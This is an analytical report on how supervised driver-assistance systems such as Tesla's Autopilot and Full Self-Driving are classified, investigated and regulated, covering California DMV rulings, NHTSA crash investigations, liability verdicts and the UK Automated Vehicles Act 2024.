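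In 2016 Smith declined to put Tesla in the same category as Uber, because Uber called its cars self-driving and was using them on the road to develop the technology. Tesla didn't call Autopilot self-driving, and its customers mainly wanted to get somewhere. By 2021 Tesla was using the name "Full Self-Driving". Its customers still wanted to get somewhere, but a selected group also had beta software that Tesla warned "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Musk had explained the public beta by saying that Tesla couldn't test every hardware configuration in all conditions internally. Smith concluded that the beta was testing and that Tesla should follow the same rules as other developers.

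He also suggested a reading of the statute that avoids the gap, in which a system in development may already have the capability to drive unmonitored, though not to do so safely. He compares such a system to children, some of whom can drive a car, but admits the comparison is imperfect.

Smith disagrees with Widen and Koopman about the legal position of Tesla's customers. Smith treats the customers as people whom Tesla designated to test its cars, so in his view Tesla needed to bring them under the testing rules. Widen and Koopman think customers can't be designees, and that Tesla therefore needed a deployment permit, which is harder to get for an unfinished system.

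A scope rule based on aspiration could cover too much, because many makers of driver assistance hope to automate more of the task one day. Smith's case against Tesla relied on firmer evidence: the product's name, the beta label, and how Tesla selected and instructed testers. The same kinds of evidence would help classify the refund agent from the opening section. If the shop uses the clerk's corrections to prepare the agent to send refunds on its own, the agent functions as an assistant but is aspirationally autonomous, and the clerk is partly a tester.

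In Safe Autonomy's *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021), Koopman accused the industry of using a "Level 2 loophole" to put autonomous test platforms on the road without oversight. He proposed leaving finished products that work like cruise control to ordinary vehicle regulation and holding test platforms to SAE J3018, a standard for the safety of road testing. Regulators could then avoid arguing about levels, but they would still have to decide when a beta release is a test.

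### What the classification saved Tesla

Tesla had a California permit to test autonomous vehicles with a driver. Hawkins wrote in January 2022 that Tesla had 32 vehicles registered with the DMV and routinely reported few or no miles in autonomous mode. The Level 2 classification kept its customers' cars out of the testing programme.

The programme's fees would hardly have mattered to Tesla. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the current rules, sets the price of a testing permit at $3,600 for up to ten vehicles and twenty drivers, plus $50 for each additional ten vehicles and twenty drivers. At those rates, a permit for 2,000 cars would cost $13,550, only slightly more than the $12,000 that one customer paid for Full Self-Driving in early 2022. Companies must also show that they can pay $5 million in damages, which a carmaker of Tesla's size could easily have done.

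The duties concerning test drivers and reporting would have been a larger burden. Companies in the programme had to report every crash, however minor, and how often drivers took control from the system (called "disengagements"). Under the current text, a manufacturer must also identify each test driver to the state and certify that the driver is competent. Tesla planned to choose new participants based on their driving data and instruct them with a video. Its engineers already recorded failures and disengagements and reviewed the footage, so Tesla had much of the information that a permit holder had to report.

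One of those duties, filing disengagement reports, may have been worth little. The California DMV dropped the requirement in 2026 because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies had to count precautionary interventions along with serious ones. They now report cases in which a test driver takes over because the system has failed.

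The classification probably helped Tesla most by letting it have paying customers try unfinished software in their own cars, and add thousands more of them, without the state's permission. If Widen and Koopman were right that this was deployment, Tesla would have needed approval first, and a system that couldn't recognise road debris would have been unlikely to get it.

In January 2022 the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, told a state senator that the department was "revisiting" its decision because of software updates, videos of dangerous use, federal investigations and the views of other experts. The formal case it later brought was about Tesla's advertising.

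### The marketing case

In November 2023 the DMV filed accusations against Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to the promise of trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV treated this promise as evidence of false advertising because the cars couldn't do what it described. Widen and Koopman had already cited it as evidence that Tesla was building a Level 4 system.

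Widen and Koopman had predicted this dilemma in 2021. If Tesla intended the feature to drive by itself, it needed permits, and if it didn't, the name was misleading. By pursuing Tesla over the name, the DMV accepted the company's position that the feature was only driver assistance, since the DMV's case depended on it.

Tesla argued that the department had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had allowed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). Tesla also claimed a constitutional right to free speech. An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025. In November the judge found the names misleading and unlawful, and proposed suspending both licences for 30 days.

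The DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and the DMV closed the matter without a suspension on 17 February 2026, according to the department's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla had sued to overturn the ruling on 13 February, claiming that the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser.

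Unless Tesla wins that suit, the case establishes that a company can't tell California's regulators that its product assists drivers while telling buyers that it drives itself. This is a real constraint, and a driver who reads "Supervised" has at least been told to supervise the car. But Tesla only had to change its wording to correct the violation. It didn't have to change the software, report how the feature performed or show that drivers were watching the road, for which the best evidence comes from crashes. The judge also didn't have to decide whether the beta programme of 2020 and 2021 had been unlicensed testing.

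### California's 2026 definition

The California DMV returned to that problem in new regulations, which it announced on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The regulations now define an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at Levels 3, 4 or 5. A test vehicle keeps that status even if a person monitors it and takes over when necessary. Uber's 2016 argument would fail under this text. The text comes close to Smith's aspirational level and adopts the 2021 edition of J3016.

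The department may also check a manufacturer's classification, using any relevant information to decide whether a feature meets the definition, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and the media. Vehicles that meet the definition face stricter rules than before. A manufacturer must submit a description of its safety case even to test with a driver, and must complete 50,000 miles in each phase of testing before moving to the next. Tesla's pilot had driven three times that distance by March 2021, so the mileage requirement alone would not have delayed it for long.

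It is less certain how the definition applies to Tesla's supervised feature. The sentence before the new one still contains the old phrase about operating without control or monitoring. "Designed with the goal" could refer to the feature as Tesla sells it or to the system that Tesla is trying to build. On the first reading, the word "Supervised" helps Tesla, so the change that cured the advertising violation also removed some of the evidence that Tesla was aiming for more automation. The rules also face a lawsuit seeking their repeal, which the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, filed shortly before the first permits for autonomous trucks, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026).

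Tesla carries paying passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area with a human safety driver in every car. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services separately from the DMV, treats this as a charter service, in the same category as limousines. *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026) reports that Tesla was on none of the commission's lists of autonomous permit holders in December 2026. It also reports that Tesla has been able to serve San José's airport since October 2025, because restrictions on autonomous services there didn't apply to cars with drivers. The publisher labels the article as AI-generated, so these claims need some caution. Tesla would first need an autonomous permit from the commission to offer the same rides without drivers.

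## Tesla Autopilot: what happened when drivers were asked to supervise

Tesla's classification of City Streets as Level 2 relied on a driver watching the road, but J3016 includes no check that the driver does so. Koopman argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the safety of such a feature depends on the human supervisor being able to intervene effectively, which he calls "easier said than done".

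Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, has produced a long record of how drivers supervise it. It combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. About two million American cars had it by April 2024, when NHTSA recorded its findings.

### The crashes in EA22-002

NHTSA began investigating after Teslas ran into emergency vehicles, and in June 2022 it expanded the inquiry into an engineering analysis, EA22-002. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use at the time or just before. For the 446 crashes from early 2018 to August 2022, investigators studied onboard video, event data recorders and logs. For the other 510, which happened over the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only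 some.

| What the investigators found | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla struck something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver cancelled Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| The Full Self-Driving beta was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Too little information to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
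| Autopilot was not fully engaged, or had no bearing on the crash | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its findings on the first three groups, which contain 467 crashes. The frontal collisions show most clearly whether drivers were watching. Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them. An attentive driver would have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact in 59 of these crashes, and at least ten seconds before in 19. A car travelling at 65 mph covers about 145 metres in five seconds.

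Most drivers reacted late or not at all. Among 135 incidents with usable records, 82% of drivers braked in the last second or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. In July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed near Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. The crash was fatal, and NHTSA thought an attentive driver could have avoided it.

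The drivers in these crashes had met Autopilot's requirements for attention. At the time, the system mainly checked for a slight turning force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply with a resting hand while looking at a phone.

The accidental cancellations have a different cause. A driver who turned the wheel hard enough switched off Autosteer, but the cruise control kept the car moving, so it could drift out of its lane with nobody steering. Investigators examined 55 such crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the driver turned the wheel. These drivers may have been trying to help, and didn't realise that they now had to do all the steering.

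NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other carmakers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" because Autopilot combined weak checks on drivers' attention with the ability to operate in many conditions. Other systems let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed, whereas Autopilot resisted the adjustment and then switched Autosteer off. This can discourage drivers from staying involved. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot", contrasting it with rivals' use of words like "assist", which suggest shared work.

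The 211 frontal collisions establish that many supervising drivers missed hazards that were in plain view for several seconds, while the system's checks registered them as attentive. They can't establish how often supervision fails, or whether people using Autopilot crash more often than people driving unaided. NHTSA started from crashes, so its data leave out the drivers who noticed a stopped truck and braked.

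### The recall and the query into the recall

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled every car it had built with Autopilot. Tesla accepted in its filing that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", and promised a software update that would make warnings more effective and show more clearly which functions were on. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation that April, describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. NHTSA concluded that foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

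Foreseeability matters for scope rules because if a maker can predict that drivers will stop watching, their inattention is partly a fault in the product. NHTSA could act on this without disputing Tesla's classification, because federal law on safety defects applies to cars at every level of automation. But defect law works after the product is on the road, and the earliest crashes in the analysis happened almost six years before the recall.

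On the day NHTSA closed its old investigation, it opened a new query into whether the recall remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released related software changes outside the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why they weren't included. In tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency couldn't find a difference between when warnings began before the update and when they began after it, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

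By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That would be an excellent result for a recall that replaces a faulty part, but the fault here was in how the car and driver worked together, and the completion rate doesn't measure whether drivers watch the road more.

### What attention studies found

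Researchers who put cameras in cars can watch how drivers supervise, which crash investigators have to reconstruct afterward. In 2021, Ian Reagan and colleagues from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the results of a four-week field trial with twenty volunteers. Ten drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, and ten drove a Range Rover that had adaptive cruise control but no continuous steering.

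At first the Volvo drivers showed little change when they used Pilot Assist. After a month they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as taking their hands off the wheel or using a phone. They were also about twelve times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Ten drivers are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the increase over time is a problem for any test that covers only drivers' first hours with a system.

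In a second IIHS study, published in 2024, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues gave 14 people a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot and set off more than 3,800 attention warnings. The drivers learned to answer the warnings quickly, so the number that escalated fell by nearly two-thirds after the first week. But they also did more things unrelated to driving and looked away more often around the time of a warning. This suggests that they had learned how much inattention the system would allow, although the drop in escalated warnings, taken alone, could mean that the warnings trained them to pay attention.

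The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, began rating these safeguards in March 2024. For a good rating, a system had to monitor both the driver's eyes and hands, escalate its alerts quickly, and slow the car if the driver didn't respond. It also had to be unavailable to a driver not wearing a seat belt. IIHS rated 11 of the 14 systems poor, two marginal and one, Lexus's Teammate, acceptable. Both of Tesla's systems were rated poor, though the car tested ran software from before the recall.

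These ratings measure design features, and nobody has shown that a better rating leads to fewer crashes. But all 14 systems were SAE Level 2, and they differed greatly in how well they checked that the driver was providing the supervision Level 2 depends on. This variation shows that regulators could require more of Level 2 makers than a warning in the owner's manual.

### Full Self-Driving and the time left to react

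Drivers using Autopilot missed hazards they had time to see. NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD) raises another problem, which is that the car may make a mistake too suddenly for even an attentive driver to correct.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.9 million Tesla cars. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of these cars seem to have stopped completely first. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Other complaints describe cars that turned into oncoming lanes or crossed double yellow lines.

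The agency accepts in the same document that a Level 2 driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic law, then asks whether some of the system's movements "forestall the driver's supervision when they are unexpectedly performed". A driver who sees the car stop at a red light has good reason to think it has recognised the light. If the car then pulls away, the driver must notice, decide that this is an error and brake before reaching the crossing traffic. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a detailed request for data, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

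Another investigation concerns fog, sun glare and dust, which can blind the cameras FSD relies on. The software is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system gave no alert about its cameras until immediately before impact, and it either lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had developed an improved detector, but by its own analysis it might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

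NHTSA upgraded this case to an engineering analysis in March 2026. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the case covers about 3.2 million cars and that this stage typically precedes a recall. The upgrade is not a finding of a defect. The traffic-violation case began at the earlier, preliminary stage.

Better software may reduce both kinds of error, but it could also make drivers less watchful, as a long run of correct refunds does to the clerk. Drivers would still have to intervene just as quickly when the car makes a mistake.

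### A reporting duty on both sides of the line

Much of this evidence exists because one federal reporting requirement applies on both sides of the line between Level 2 and Level 3. In June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system or an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. All 510 crashes in the second part of the Autopilot analysis were reported under this order.

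Makers of Level 2 systems never had the same reporting duties as companies with automated driving systems. A Level 2 maker originally had to report a crash within a day of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag went off, or a vehicle needed towing. Companies with automated driving systems had to report these crashes too, and send monthly reports on minor ones.

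An amendment that took effect in June 2025 loosened the reporting rules for both Level 2 and automated driving systems, but widened the difference between them. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes. Level 2 makers no longer have to report a crash whose only listed consequence is a tow, while minor crashes involving automated driving systems must still be reported if property damage exceeds $1,000. A driverless taxi that dents a parked car may therefore appear in the federal data, while a supervised Tesla that slides into a barrier may not if nobody is hurt and the airbags don't deploy. Some of the slippery-road crashes in the Autopilot analysis were probably similar to the Tesla example.

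There are good reasons for the difference. Carmakers have millions of Level 2 cars on the road and often don't hear about small crashes, whereas a robotaxi operator learns of even minor ones. Having fewer trivial reports also gives investigators more time for serious crashes. But the change removes information about Level 2 cars, for which regulators depend most on crash data because carmakers generally need no permit or safety case before selling them.

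The order also lets companies keep much of what they report confidential. On 22 August 2026 a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed Phillip Eastman, who was driving in the other direction. The police said the driver had lost control, and news coverage didn't mention driver assistance. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) matched the crash to a redacted federal report in which Tesla had marked its system "Verified Engaged". *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes more such matches.

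However, driver assistance can be engaged during a crash without being at fault. In June 2026 a Model 3 struck a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The car was reportedly using driver assistance, and NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special investigations of such Tesla crashes since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). A month later, federal investigators said that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Without the detailed record, people may blame the software for a driver's mistake, or the driver for a software failure.

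The crash data may also be incomplete. Tesla reported the fatal crash in the low-visibility investigation on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened. NHTSA believes that limits in how Tesla labelled its internal data could have caused the company to under-report similar crashes. The agency has been examining Tesla's crash reporting in a separate inquiry.

### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla publishes crash statistics in defence of supervised driving. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, compared with one per 993,000 miles for Teslas driven without it and about one per 702,000 miles for American drivers in general. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a supervised Tesla is about nine times as safe as the average car.

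The comparison between Autopilot's crash rate and the national rate has several faults. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are rarer than on city streets, and the average American car is older than the average Tesla. NHTSA also notes that Tesla typically counts only crashes in which an airbag or a similar protective device deployed, and that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. A national rate based on all police-reported crashes would therefore include more than five crashes for each one in which an airbag deployed. Tesla also misses some severe crashes, because a car can't report one if it has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna.

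Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot removes some of these problems, but the roads still differ. A fair test would compare similar cars and drivers on the same roads and define a crash the same way for both groups.

Even then, the result would describe the driver and the system together. A low crash rate might mean that the software seldom errs, or that drivers often correct its mistakes. The first explanation would support letting the driver look away, but the second would make that dangerous. Koopman (2023) told a congressional committee that Level 2 technology is a convenience feature that needs a driver's oversight. The published figures are too crude to prove him wrong or to prove that Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving.

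### Who took the blame

On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car some months earlier. Federal crash investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, and that Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. They also criticised how Uber supervised its test drivers.

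In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for a criminal case against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

An analysis by btw.media sets out what each party could have changed before the crash. Vasquez, the only party to face criminal punishment, controlled her attention, the steering and the brakes on that trip. Uber controlled the software, the staffing, the training and the review of video from the cars. Uber and Volvo together controlled the arrangement that switched off the car's factory collision avoidance. Arizona set the terms for testing on its roads.

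Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish drew the idea from older accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where accounts of "human error" focused on operators who had worked with confusing instruments.

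Elish's idea doesn't absolve Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and who had working brakes. Elish compares responsibility with control, and in Tempe the company with the most control over the system faced no charges. A higher classification alone wouldn't have changed this, since J3016 would already count a prototype like Uber's as an automated driving system.

A Florida jury divided the blame for a Tesla crash differently. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone. He bent to look for it as the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee admitted he was wrong to let the phone distract him, and settled with the victims separately (Fortune, 2025).

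Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking, and he knew he had to watch the road. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla had misled drivers about the system, partly by calling it Autopilot. In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists the damages as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

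Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. It asked for a new trial, arguing that the verdict "flies in the face of basic Florida tort law", according to Electrek (2026). Judge Beth Bloom rejected the request in February 2026.

The case is now before a federal appeals court. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in support of Tesla, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They want the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensatory award. They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driving systems failed in committee in March.

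The verdict shows that a manufacturer can be held liable even when its system is labeled Level 2 and the driver was plainly careless. But a single jury reached it under one state's law, more than six years after the crash. Victims with less persistent lawyers, or without data from the car, might never reach a verdict.

### Koopman's proposal to presume a defect

Koopman wants a more direct legal route to this kind of result. In April 2026 he proposed presuming a product defect in crashes that involve a driver's inattention. In an ordinary defect case, the injured person must prove that the design was faulty, which can require expert witnesses and a long fight over the maker's data. A presumption would shift that burden to the company, which already has the engineering records, camera footage and logs.

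The presumption would also change what the company gains from a Level 2 classification. A carmaker can now cite the driver's distraction in its defence. Under the presumption, that distraction would raise the question of why the car kept going, so carmakers would have more to gain from good monitoring. EA22-002 supports this with its finding that other Level 2 makers had already built systems that kept drivers more involved.

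One objection is that drivers can defeat almost any safeguard. Some hang weights on the steering wheel, and a person can stare at the road while thinking about something else. If the company could never rebut the presumption, it would be liable whenever a customer was careless. A company might reasonably escape liability by proving that its system monitored the driver well and that the driver deliberately got around it. Crashes like the one in Katy need a separate answer, because flooring the accelerator is a different kind of error from inattention.

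Koopman's earlier work with Widen, *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, proposes that courts treat the software as a "Computer Driver" and find it negligent whenever it drives less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired person would. It also sets out how to judge a human driver's share of the fault when the computer hands over control. Under that approach, the software in the Teslas that pulled away from red lights into traffic would have been negligent if it counted as the driver. At Level 2 it doesn't, because the person in the seat is legally still driving, so the presumption of a defect would matter most for cars that the rules for automated driving don't cover.

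## Britain and the European Union: a legal test and an approval for supervised systems

An American carmaker largely decides for itself whether its product assists the driver or drives the car. Britain has passed a law under which the government decides this when a company wants its car to count as self-driving. The European Union also requires approval for systems that only assist, and Tesla's supervised system is now going through that process.

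### The British self-driving test

Between 2018 and 2020 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, held three consultations on automated vehicles. According to their joint report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), respondents wanted a bright line between systems that need a person's attention and those that don't, citing the "problem of passivity": people find it harder to monitor a task than to perform it. The commissions concluded that the law needs to make clear when a person stops being responsible for the driving, and that a public authority should decide which features qualify.

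Parliament adopted much of this in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Under section 1, a vehicle satisfies the self-driving test if it meets two conditions:

- Its design is meant to let it travel autonomously by means of some feature.
- It is capable of doing so safely and legally.

A vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The test applies to particular places and circumstances, so a car may pass it for motorways but fail it for towns.

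The first condition resembles design intent in SAE J3016, but the second has no equivalent there. A car that drives badly keeps its SAE level but would fail the British test. The wording about monitoring would also help classify the refund agent. A clerk who watches the queue, ready to press the stop button, is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention, but one who reads a list at the end of the day isn't.

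The government must also publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make the roads safer overall. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had found that respondents disagreed about how safe the vehicles should be. Some would have accepted cars 5% to 10% safer than human drivers, because these would save lives at once and improve with use. Others thought the public would want much safer cars, and representatives of cyclists, pedestrians and horse riders objected to any overall gain in safety that left their own group worse off. The commissions called the choice political and left it to ministers. The Act sets a higher standard than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or tired.

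### Why the Act's categories don't match the SAE levels

The commissions used much of J3016's vocabulary but did not tie their recommendations to its levels. The Act's self-driving test and its rules on authorisation and liability also do not use numbered levels. Each authorisation must label every self-driving feature as "user-in-charge" or "no-user-in-charge". With a user-in-charge feature, someone sits in the driving seat and may have to take over. With a no-user-in-charge feature, the vehicle can travel with only passengers or with nobody aboard, while a licensed operator oversees the journey.

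These labels correspond only roughly to Level 3 and Level 4. A Level 4 motorway feature that hands over to a person at the exit could well be a user-in-charge feature. Some Level 3 features might not qualify as self-driving, because under J3016 the person is expected to react to an evident failure, such as a tyre blowout, even if the car hasn't asked for help. The person is also expected to respond to "obvious circumstances" under German law and to emergency vehicles under French law.

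The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission rejected all three expectations as too much to ask of people told they needn't pay attention. Even alert drivers often mishandle a blowout, and someone who is deaf or playing loud music may not hear a siren. In the commissions' view, a self-driving feature must be safe enough even if the user responds only to a clear and timely request to take over. A Level 3 feature that relied on its user to notice a burst tyre would not meet that standard.

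### Who answers for a speeding car

The company that puts a car forward becomes its *authorised self-driving entity*. It may be the carmaker or the software developer, and it must be reputable, financially sound and competent. It has general responsibility for ensuring that the car keeps passing the test. The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the car breaks traffic law or no longer passes the test.

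The person in the driving seat becomes the *user-in-charge* while the feature is engaged, and can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives. They still have other duties, such as paying tolls, insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts. The commissions also recommended that users-in-charge be licensed, sober and awake.

When the car needs the person to drive, it issues a *transition demand*, which starts a *transition period*. Under the Act, the government must set requirements for cars that make these demands. Anyone who may legally sit in the seat, including disabled people, must be able to perceive the demand. The period must be long enough for them to prepare and take control, and the car must keep driving safely and legally until it ends. If nobody takes over, the car must still respond safely.

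Suppose a speed camera catches an authorised car driving itself at 37 mph in a 30 mph zone, the speeds the commissions used in their own example. The legal outcome depends on when the camera flashes.

| Moment | Person in the driving seat | Authorised self-driving entity |
|---|---|---|
| Before any transition demand | Immune | Answers to the regulator |
| During the transition period, with the car still driving | Immune | Answers to the regulator |
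| Just after the person takes over | Drives again, but isn't liable for the speed the car had already reached if they then drive carefully | Answers for the speeding that occurred while the feature was engaged |
| After the period ends with no response | Open to prosecution as the driver, unless the car failed to deal safely with the lack of response | May also answer, if the authorisation treats the feature as still engaged |

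In the first case, the police would write to the car's registered keeper, who would reply that the car was driving itself. The police would then refer the matter to the regulator, which could order the company to fix the fault, compensate other road users or pay a penalty. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission did not want automatic fines. A human driver who stops in a box junction may get a £130 penalty, but the regulator would first ask the company how and why its car had stopped there.

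A person who claims the immunity in court has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period hadn't expired. They will need the car's records for this, and the commissions recommended that every authorised car log when its system switches on and off.

A car that gets no response should be slowing down, so the last row is less harsh than it looks. If the car carries on at 37 mph, it has probably breached the requirement to deal safely with the situation, in which case the immunity still applies. The user only has to produce enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A more likely offence is stopping in a live motorway lane. The commissions expected early cars to do this when nobody took over, and would hold the user liable.

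Whether that is fair depends on the length of the transition period. The commissions found no clear evidence of how long people need to resume driving, though reviews suggested that ten seconds may be adequate. If the regulator accepts too short a period, the person in the seat will take the blame for a handover they had no real chance to manage, much like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones.

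Injured people don't have to wait for any of this, because under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates them directly without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault.

### What the Act leaves to the maker

In a supervised car, the driver would be responsible for the speeding at every moment in the table, because the Act shifts responsibility only for authorised vehicles. Authorisation requires a company willing to take responsibility for the car. Using a car with nobody in a position to control it will be an offence unless it has an authorised feature and a licensed operator, so a driverless taxi service can't avoid the scheme. A carmaker that keeps a person at the wheel may sell a system that could pass the test without ever seeking authorisation, which leaves the driver responsible.

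Like the SAE levels, the British test therefore doesn't stop a company from understating what its car can do. But the Act makes doing so less commercially appealing by controlling what the company may tell buyers.

Section 78 lets the government reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles. According to Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026), regulations laid in July 2026 list eight, including "self-driving", "driverless", "autonomous" and "drive itself". A carmaker may still advertise "autonomous emergency braking", because "automated" and "autonomous" are restricted only when they describe the whole vehicle's capabilities. Section 79 more generally makes it an offence to confuse people about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself. Either offence can lead to an unlimited fine and up to two years in prison.

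Under the confusion offence, courts must assume that an unauthorised vehicle can't drive itself safely and legally, so a company can't defend its advertisement by proving that its car can. It has to get the car authorised first. Even the name that California's regulators accepted, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", contains a term that Britain will restrict.

The Department for Transport has commercial as well as safety reasons for the restrictions. In a policy paper quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Car makers face 'self-driving' marketing restrictions in Britain*, it argues that overselling driver assistance "undermines trust" in both kinds of system and slows their adoption.

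### How much of the Act is in force

Most of this system isn't in force yet. The official text of the Act, updated to 12 June 2026, marks the self-driving test, authorisation and the user-in-charge's immunity as prospective. Two sections on tampering and unsuitable parts, which now cover software, have applied since January 2026, and the permit scheme for automated taxis and buses has applied since 15 May. The marketing offences are due to take effect on 7 January 2027, before carmakers can apply for the authorisation that would let them call a vehicle "self-driving". From that date until they can apply, the reserved terms will be allowed only for vehicles that the government has listed under the 2018 law.

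The government can't authorise any vehicle until the statement of safety principles takes effect. It was still consulting on a draft in the summer of 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. Nobody has tested the division of responsibility in the speeding example on a real road or in court, and much will depend on regulations the government has yet to write.

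### Two UN regulations, one for each side of the line

Britain's scheme adds a step to an older system of vehicle approval. In much of the world outside the United States, a carmaker can't sell a new model until a public authority approves it. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe administers an agreement on these approvals that covers 56 countries, according to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission. An authority in one of these countries can test a system against a UN regulation, and other countries that apply the regulation accept the result.

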